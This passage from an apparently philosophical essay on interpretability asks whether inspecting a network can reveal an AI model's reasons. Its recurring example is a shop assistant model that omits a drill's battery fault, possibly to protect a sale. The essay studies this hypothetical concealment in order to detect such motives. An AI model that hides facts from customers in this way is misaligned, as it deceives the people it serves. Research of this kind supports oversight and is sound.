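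Behaviour can also separate states that look alike internally. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose. Throughout a trial, a barrister might accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she says, but acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief follows the evidence. A probe that detects "the client is innocent" in a model's activations would probably not tell the two apart, so Friedman and Duede recommend changing the stakes and the evidence and watching what the model does. They conclude that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it wants.

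### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing, and the machine stores them. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, and we could predict them very well by taking the intentional stance. Yet Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

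If the shop's assistant worked like this, the only reason for leaving out the fault would be the one the programmer had when writing that reply. The behaviour would not reveal this, but anyone who looked at the causal pathway would see it immediately.

The obvious response is that nobody could build the machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible exchanges of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that handles such variety has to produce its answers from something more compact than a list of them. Othello-GPT, for example, succeeds with games left out of its training. Wide-ranging competence is therefore good evidence that a system is doing more than looking up answers.

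Block answered that the machine only has to be possible, because interpretationists say what it is to have a belief, and a possible system that behaved perfectly without any beliefs would refute them. This seems right, but interpretationists can still respond. Some accept that the machine would have beliefs. A less drastic response is to require that the behaviour not come from a stored list of replies. That condition concerns the system's internals, but checking it requires far less than knowing the full causal pathway.

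A more modest version of Block's worry applies to real models. A model that can reason about most products may still have memorized a few stock summaries, perhaps including the drill summary. Its general competence would not show that it had reasoned on this occasion.

### Goals and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a more technical difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Suppose the engineer knew what the assistant would do in every possible situation. Call this complete record its policy, π. To explain π, she divides it into a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes any biases or errors of reasoning:

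p(R) = π

Many pairs give the same policy. Three of them are always available:

- The assistant's goal is to do exactly what π prescribes, and it plans perfectly.
- Its goal is the exact opposite, and its planner always chooses the worst option.
- It has no goal, and its planner produces π whatever goal it is given.

A preference for simplicity does not reliably eliminate these three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Running the planner on the goal in any correct pair produces the policy π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest correct pair. Each of the three pairs can be specified by adding a few fixed lines to a program for π, so no sensible explanation can be much simpler than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation will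 usually be more complex, because it has to specify a boundary between goals and mistakes as well as the behaviour.

So the engineer could not tell from the complete record whether the assistant wanted sales and pursued them well, or wanted customers to know about faults and always pursued that badly. To decide between these, she has to assume something about how well it reasons.

Interpretationists do presume, when they take the intentional stance, that a system is largely rational. This excludes a planner that always chooses the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann would reply, correctly, that the presumption doesn't come from the behaviour. However, it doesn't exclude the first pair, because that pair's planner is perfectly rational. Zerilli meets the same problem with risk-scoring software, whose goal may amount to no more than doing whatever it does.

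Dennett's patterns can have exceptions, which helps here because the theorem requires each pair to reproduce the policy exactly. The description "It keeps summaries short but gets one in ten wrong" isn't exact, but it is far shorter than a goal that lists every response. Allowing for errors would not exclude the opposite goal paired with a planner that gets things backwards, because reversing both takes only a few extra words. Only the presumption of rationality excludes that pair, so an interpretationist needs both the presumption and the allowance for errors.

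Even then, two short and plausible accounts may differ on which responses are mistakes. If the assistant sometimes leaves out a serious fault, it may be trying to be brief and going too far, or trying to protect a sale and succeeding. Dennett considered a similar case, in which two people agree on everything a machine will do but not on which of its outputs are errors. He thought the question of which machine it really was had no answer.

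### A model divided against itself

The intentional stance treats a system as one agent with a reasonably coherent outlook. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a reason to doubt that language models fit this picture, and credits most of the discussion to Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. A model might have a belief while it processes one token and lack it at the next. One circuit might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. Factors in the underlying model might also shape what the assistant writes without the assistant character being aware of them.

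Goldstein and Lederman's proposal deals with a model that seems to want different things in different conversations, but Lindsey's divisions could arise within a single sentence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* tries to avoid this problem by defining a motivation broadly enough that a model's parts don't all have to agree. If something simple explains the behaviour across many contexts, investigators can call it a motivation whatever else is going on inside the model.

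People are divided too. A smoker may light a cigarette while disapproving of it, and we can tell the disapproval is hers because it affects what she does at other times, such as buying nicotine patches and asking her friends not to offer her cigarettes. Friedman and Duede mention theories on which a person's beliefs are fragmented and different situations bring out different ones, so an observer has to watch the person in many settings to discover them all. An interpretationist could describe a divided model in the same way.

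Suppose a unit in the shop's assistant represents that the customer ought to hear about the fault, and is active while the assistant fails to mention it. If the same unit makes the assistant admit the omission when a customer asks, or add warnings when the fault is dangerous, then a good account of the assistant's behaviour will include something like reluctance. If the unit would make no difference to behaviour in any situation, an interpretationist will say it has no bearing on what the assistant wants. And if the behaviour varied so finely from one situation to the next that no short description predicted it, the assistant would have no aims to discover.

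### What looking inside could add

Someone who holds this view still has good reason to examine the network. A claim about what the assistant would do covers endless situations, and the engineer can test only a few thousand. Understanding the mechanism can help her choose which ones. Researchers who understood how OpenAI's sparse model counted brackets predicted that it would fail on very long lists, which ordinary testing might have missed. Examining a pathway might also reveal that the assistant's frankness depends on some rare phrase that no tester would think to try.

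Activations are also data, and they can contain patterns of the kind Dennett described. If a short description of an aim makes both the assistant's summaries and its internal states easier to predict, it compresses the combined data more than a rival description that fits only the summaries. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, one that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short program can interpret it that way. An aim that the engineer could read off the activations with a simple rule would do better on this test than one that needed a separate exception for every case.

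In these uses of internal evidence, behaviour still determines what the system's reasons are. Suppose the engineer finds a unit labelled "concealment" that is active whenever the assistant leaves out a fault. She changes the length limit, the price of the drill and the customer's plans, and each time the assistant does what an honest assistant short of space would do. A follower of Dretske would want to know what the unit represents and whether it caused the omission. An interpretationist confident that the same pattern would hold in every other situation would conclude that the label was wrong.

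## Whether a fully known network settles which explanation is true

A follower of Dretske would be more reluctant to give up the label "concealment". She would ask which steps the network takes to produce the summary, and whether hiding the fault is one of them. Since the engineer can read and change every number in the network, it seems that this question must have a single answer and that enough work would find it.

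### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction makes precise what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. It compares two causal models. One is the network itself, whose variables are the values of its neurons, and the other is a simple algorithm with only a few variables. A rule, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a companion rule, ω, does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

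τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

So intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The two models match both in what actually happens and in what would happen under an intervention.

Geiger and colleagues apply this to the network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, a task psychologists have also given to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons. The answer should be yes for two circles followed by two stars, because both pairs match, and for a circle and a square followed by a star and a moon, because neither pair does. It should be no for two circles followed by a star and a moon, because only the first pair matches. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then answers yes if B₁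 and B₂ are equal.

A small hand-built network can carry this out. Give each object a number, x₁ to x₄, and let the first two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are at zero if the first two objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so "h₁ equals h₂" means "the first pair matches". Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, and later neurons compare the results.

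One can test the translation on an input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't, so that the network answers no. One then overwrites h₁ and h₂ with their values from another input, whose first pair didn't match. According to the algorithm, both pairs should now register as mismatched and the answer should change to yes. The network's answer does change to yes. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They score a proposed match between algorithm and network by how often such swaps have the effect the algorithm predicts, and a perfect match scores 100%.

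### Variables that no group of neurons carries

Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Researchers could not find any group of neurons in the trained network that corresponded to B₁ or B₂, so they had to rotate the activation space first. Suppose, for simplicity, that one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Neither neuron holds p alone, but half their sum is p and half their difference is q. To change p without changing q, an engineer has to change both neurons by the same amount. A rotation redescribes a whole layer this way, using axes that each mix many neurons, without losing information.

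This result fits the view that reasons lie at a higher level than the units. The network contained the steps that psychologists had proposed, although nobody could have found them by examining neurons one at a time or in groups. But if researchers may redescribe the network before looking for an algorithm, they need to know how much redescription to allow.

Geiger and colleagues give an example that many people would think goes too far. A circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. No part of it records whether the second pair matches. But we can define a variable for the second pair from the two values the circuit does compute, because together they determine whether that pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is no, the second pair can't match. With suitable interventions, the circuit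 then counts as carrying out the two-step algorithm. These interventions are peculiar, however. To change the variable for the first pair alone, an experimenter has to set a value and also rewire the part that gives the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair of objects.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit on redescription, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

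- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce exactly the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The proof in effect turns the redescription into a lookup table. An activation treated as an exact real number can take more values than there are inputs, so the redescription can give every variable a different value for each input. Each variable then identifies the whole input, whatever its label. An interchange intervention combines values from different inputs into a state that never occurs naturally. The redescription assigns each such combination to an unused state of the layer that leads to the output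 the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning what they have in common.

Suppose one algorithm leaves out the drill's fault because the shop set a length limit, and another leaves it out because the fault would put the customer off. If both would write the same summaries as the assistant for every request under consideration, then by the theorem, the engineer can find either one in the network. She can choose almost any account of how the assistant arrived at its summaries, as long as it yields the same summaries.

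The last condition excludes networks that fail at the task, so the evidence about those comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues compared redescriptions that only pick out neurons, linear ones such as rotations, and flexible non-linear ones that are themselves small neural networks. On the puzzle about pairs, the linear redescriptions matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network did the computation. This difference between layers disappeared with the non-linear redescriptions, which also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

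The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on sentences in which two people find a mango and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest had learned the task. Yet under non-linear redescriptions, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly. An untrained model has not learned to identify the recipient, so the algorithm must have come from the redescription.

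Even if a redescription exists, researchers may not be able to find it in practice. The flexible maps scored only about 50%, no better than guessing, for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, probably because they were too small to store such a complicated function. A larger map might succeed.

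### An older argument about rocks

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made similar arguments against simple theories of what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If running a program requires only some mapping from the object's states to the program's, we can pair the rock's first state with the program's first state, its second with the second, and so on. By that standard, the rock runs the program and every other program of the same length.

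David Chalmers replied that the object must also have parts that correspond to the program's parts and have the same causal relations to one another. The rock fails this test because nothing in it would have responded to a different input as the program would. Many people thought causal requirements like this had solved the problem.

Causal abstraction imposes such requirements, so Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. They also point out that a strict interventionist cannot object to the contrived redescriptions, since each one gives complete control over the network and correct answers to every what-if question about the algorithm. This is a serious problem for the permissive view of explanation, because an engineer who asks only for the right causes and predictions has no grounds for preferring a sensible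 account of the network to a contrived one.

### How many explanations a tiny network has

Even ordinary explanations of a fully known network can conflict without the network settling which is true. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This can be computed in several ways. For example, "either, but not both" gives the same answers as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", but the intermediate steps are different. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit in it.

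The researchers found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every reading that was consistent with the neurons feeding into it. This left 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where the steps might occur. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the neurons with a perfect score on interchange interventions, including at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations conflict, because they propose different steps or put the same steps in different places.

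As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Even so, no network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

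Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Researchers have since found many circuits for a single behaviour in language models too, though they disagree about whether those circuits do the same thing.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should write "D". The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. Rare and common tokens gave different circuits, but so did repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and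 vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules. They conclude that a search for circuits finds one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism.

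*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that varying seven choices a researcher has to make when searching for a circuit produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The shop's owner can ignore the differences if the circuits differ only in which of several redundant connections they include, but if they do different things, the explanation she gets depends partly on the engineer's settings.

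Even a single search can find rival causes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered the first step alone. This usually made the model favour the first-step answer ("Simba") over the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two sets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

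### Circuits that the model does not use

Sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues ought to have fewer rival explanations, because most of their weights are zero, which leaves few connections. A later replication confirmed that such models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones and that the circuits look interpretable. But it also showed that the pruning method, which searches for the smallest set of units that can do a task, sometimes finds circuits that the full model doesn't use.

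In one test, a model had to continue a phrase about a named character with "he" or "she", and about 10 units were enough to do it well. The replication then used a nonsense task, in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to do this. Yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. This circuit was larger than the one for the real task, but 30 units is still very few.

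Pruning also changed what some units did. One unit separated questions from statements only after pruning. Another responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit. An attention head that picked out the character's name in the full model attended equally to every word after pruning. An engineer who labelled these parts by studying the pruned circuit would have been wrong about what they did in the full model.

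The most worrying result involved sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, where a model can get the pronoun right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the original sentences, but many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both people had the same gender.

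In Méloux and colleagues' work, the evidence from inside a network fit thousands of explanations. Here, the full model's behaviour rules out one of the two methods, but the search often chose that one anyway. The pruning is at fault, and sparse training may still be a good idea. These failures also don't discredit the circuit for counting brackets, which is credible because it correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs.

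### Restricting how researchers may redescribe a network

The simplest answer to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear redescriptions, such as rotations, because their proof then no longer works. In their experiments with the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored well only after training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Another reason for the restriction is that the next layer of a network begins by multiplying and adding, so it can easily use information that a linear map can find.

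However, some networks do not store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat a series of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the series as a magnitude. A researcher who used only linear maps would miss this. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network, so even linear maps may add something that the network lacks. They were somewhat inclined towards the linear view but could not justify it formally.

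*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proposes a stricter limit. Its method selects some activations to keep and reads them unchanged, without a learned translation that could contain a lookup table.

Restrictions of this sort remove the absurd result that an untrained model carries out a sophisticated algorithm. They don't leave a unique explanation, because the 45,543 readings of the exclusive-or network came from dividing the values of single neurons into high and low, without any flexible maps. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account.

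### Harder tests for circuits

The pruning failures call for better experiments. Setting a neuron to zero, for example, can put a network into a state it would never normally reach. In another of Yavuz's studies, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 were close to additive and also appeared on new questions, which suggested that the group was part of the mechanism for recalling capitals. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model's performance depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals.

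Researchers can also test a circuit more strictly by leaving on only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Another proposal is to disable random or adversarially chosen subsets of the units outside a circuit, instead of removing them all at once. If those units are irrelevant, disabling any subset of them should leave the network's answer unchanged. When they are all removed at once, a search may find a circuit that passes the test only because the effects of the removals happen to cancel out.

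Tests like these would expose many false circuits, perhaps including some of the 85 exclusive-or circuits, which only had to work in isolation. They would probably still leave more than one explanation, since the 159 matches between algorithms and neurons had already passed every interchange test the researchers set. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out, but nobody has shown that this would leave exactly one explanation.

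### New inputs and further training

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network carries out every algorithm that some redescription can match to it, but they think that not every such match explains much. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a match if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of responses from a network that would never change. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training.

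Suppose a child solves the puzzle about pairs when the pairs are made of shapes or faces. If she does it by judging whether each pair matches, she should also be able to solve it when one pair is made of arrows pointing up or down. If she can't, she was tracking something narrower than "these two are the same". An algorithm that a researcher has imposed on a network through a contrived redescription would probably fail this test, because the network has no way to fit new objects into it.

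One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments strongly supports this. In their main study of the sentences about giving, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When they tested with new names, even the most flexible redescriptions failed on the untrained model. The same kind of redescription still matched the algorithm perfectly on the trained model, and linear ones did reasonably well there. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, without restricting the redescription.

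There is also some evidence that a good match helps predict behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers located an algorithm's variables using only linear maps, and this helped them predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price falls between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

Whether new inputs expose a wrong explanation depends on which inputs are chosen. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. If the inputs are always equal during testing, an explanation that credits the wrong one passes as a causal abstraction, but it fails when they differ. One suggestion in the discussion of the puzzle is to add the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. Its predictions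 would then be correct, but it would still credit the wrong input. The shop's engineer would face the same problem if every request she tested had both a length limit and a product with faults that would put a buyer off.

Testing on new inputs rules out more bad explanations than the other remedies, but it can't always leave only one explanation. "Either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" agree on every possible input. Further training might distinguish them, if a network that really computes "both" as an intermediate step more easily learns another task that needs that step. Even then, two explanations could make the same predictions about everything the network might later learn.

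Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should expect this. Evidence narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a set that the available tests can't tell apart, and new kinds of test can divide the set further. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet. On this approach, a claim about a network is secure if it holds in every remaining explanation.

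So the engineer may not need a single explanation. If every surviving account of the drill summary traces the omission to the length limit, and the accounts differ only over which neurons were involved, she can tell the owner that the limit was responsible without choosing between them. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

Her position is harder if one surviving account includes a step at which the network registers that the fault would put the customer off, while another goes straight from the product file to the same summary. More requests won't help her choose between them, because both accounts predict the same responses. Followers of Dennett will say there is nothing left to discover. Followers of Dretske will disagree, because they think the assistant's reason depends on whether that step exists, and they may have to look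 for the answer in how training shaped the network.

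## Whether the same reason always runs through the same parts

Suppose the training records settle the matter, and the engineer learns which units made the shop's assistant leave out the drill's battery fault. The next day the assistant omits a fault from its summary of a kettle, but those units are inactive. It may have had a different reason this time, or the same reason carried by different units. In the second case, her explanation of the drill summary was correct but is little help in explaining the kettle summary.

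A mental state is multiply realizable if different physical states can implement it. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how common such states are and what follows if they are common.

### Pain, money and emergency calls

The idea began as an objection to the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposed that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism. Functionalists define such a state by its causes and effects, so pain is whatever state results from injury and leads a creature to cry out and look for relief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. If even one mental state had different physical correlates in a human and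 an octopus, the brain-state theory would be false.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned this into an argument about laws. One example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, and physics may well explain each one, but people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". It would also have to include every possible kind of money.

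Each item on the list may obey its own physical law, but Fodor denied that joining these laws with "or" produces another law. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. But he did not think it was a law that sunlight or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. So even a complete physical account of each payment would not include Gresham's law. Fodor expected psychology to be related to neurology in the same way.

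In an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, an American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone box and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what she saw and what she wants can predict that she will dial 1 again. We would miss this general pattern if we had only a record of her nerves and muscles, because it would link just one of the countless ways of learning the emergency number to one of the countless sequences of finger movements that can dial it.

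Fodor also considered the reply that we need psychology only because brains are hard to inspect. He answered that "even if brains were out where they can be looked at", we would not know what to look for, because we lack a theory that sorts neural events into psychological kinds. A neural network is very nearly a brain that can be looked at, and engineers who inspect one face the difficulty Fodor described.

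### Jade and corkscrews

Kim, who also made the exclusion argument, drew the opposite lesson from multiple realizability. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on a thousand pieces of jadeite give no evidence about nephrite, so samples cannot properly support a generalization about jade. Kim argued that if different mechanisms produce pain in different animals, pain is like jade. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* quotes, and disputes, his claim that such kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Kim thought we should instead look for local explanations, one for each kind of nervous system. Temperature is a precedent in physics, since it is one thing in a gas and something else in a solid or a plasma.

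A local explanation would be enough for the engineer if it covered her model. But if different units can carry the same aim in one model on different days, the explanation might cover only a single summary. Some philosophers think the same belief could also take different neural forms in one person.

Critics reply that some generalizations hold even though their instances have nothing physical in common, such as those about a good night's sleep or products made by one company. Ned Block thinks Kim is right about some properties of a mental state and wrong about others. Properties may carry over from one mechanism to another if some process selected the mechanisms for having them, but not if they come from the peculiarities of one mechanism. This distinction is useful for networks because training is a selection process. If training rewarded the assistant for respecting length limits, the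 engineer can expect it to respect them whichever units produce the behavior, but she can't expect that silencing the units that produced it on Monday will have any effect on Tuesday.

Other critics doubt that there is much multiple realization to explain. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, challenged the claim by examining how neuroscientists distinguish brain areas. Neuroscientists do this partly by comparing species and asking what each area is for, and they have learned a great deal about human vision from macaques. In a 1999 version of the argument, Bechtel and Mundale added that philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains, counting anything that makes an animal flinch and withdraw as the same pain but any small anatomical difference as a different brain state. They argued that when both are described at the same level of detail, similar mental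 states go with similar brain states.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists a 2016 work by Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro among those that question how widespread the phenomenon is. Polger had earlier applied the point about detail to octopuses, whose mental states he thinks may be similar to ours without being the same. Shapiro argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two ways of being a corkscrew, because the difference between the metals has nothing to do with pulling corks. If two devices differ in ways that matter to the job, he adds, they may have so little in common that any law covering both is "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps catch mice.

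The engineer can use this as a test. If two groups of units each write the same value along the same direction, and the same later layers read it, they are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, and at a slightly coarser level of description nothing has changed between Monday and Tuesday. But suppose one group shortens summaries when the shop sets a limit, and the other does so when the next fact would put a buyer off. Both produce three sentences, but they respond to different changes in the request, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one aim implemented in two ways.

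For networks, the claim that one state can run through different parts may be about redundant parts within one model, separate training runs, or differently worded requests with the same meaning. The evidence differs in each case.

### Backups inside one model

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters completes facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They removed one attention layer's contribution to the answer by replacing its output with values from other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

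Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a small change after removing a part does not show that the part was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues asked whether we should attribute the answer to the original layer or to the parts that make up for its loss. On a run with nothing removed, the original layer seems the better choice, for the same reason that Suzy, not Billy, broke the window.

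Whether self-repair is also multiple realization depends on how the loss is made up. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple cases. Let x be what one part contributes, u the value that x has on a normal run, and f what a later part adds, so that the output is

y = x + f

In the first case, f is 0 when x equals u, and otherwise f is u. If someone sets x to zero, the later part supplies the missing u and the output does not change. In the second case, f is always −x. Setting x to zero also leaves the output unchanged, but only because the later part had been cancelling x. A later part is a second realizer of whatever the first part carried if it takes over the first part's job, but not if it merely stops opposing the first part.

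In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, other parts seem to take over when the main ones are removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main attention heads for this task changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

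Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same effect when removed alone. The difference appears only after the main units are removed. Their method therefore removes each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

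Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these backups were never dormant. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting that signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). Over this range, the contribution of a later unit r followed a nearly straight line:

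E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. On a normal run the unit contributes −1.0, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal neutralized, it contributes +0.5. A researcher who compared only those two runs would think the unit had switched on to support the verdict, although it followed the same rule in both.

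Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the units' behaviour at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues showed that freezing the backups at their normal values prevents much of the repair, but the same result would be expected if the backups were released counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. The evidence for their own law comes mainly from one kind of question, so it may not cover every case.

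Parts of a model often oppose each other even when nobody interferes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This pattern developed during training. GPT-2 doesn't show it, so the pattern can't explain the backups in GPT-2's circuit for names. But it makes released opposition a more plausible explanation of self-repair in the newer models, so self-repair there is weaker evidence that one state has several carriers.

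### Separately trained models and separately trained dictionaries

When the shop installs a retrained version of the assistant, the engineer wants to know whether her old findings still apply. Neurons rarely correspond one to one between training runs, so researchers usually compare features instead. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them.

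Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such dictionaries several times on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features. The model was identical each time, so the variation came from the dictionaries. The result is therefore not evidence that networks carry the same information in many ways, though it is sometimes taken as such. An entry for brevity could disappear when the engineer retrains her dictionary, even though the assistant has not changed.

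Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur from one dictionary to the next carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable features matter little individually, and different dictionaries often use them to divide the same small region of activation space in different ways. An engineer who described the region instead of the individual features would have a more stable explanation. This follows Bechtel and Mundale's advice about levels of detail.

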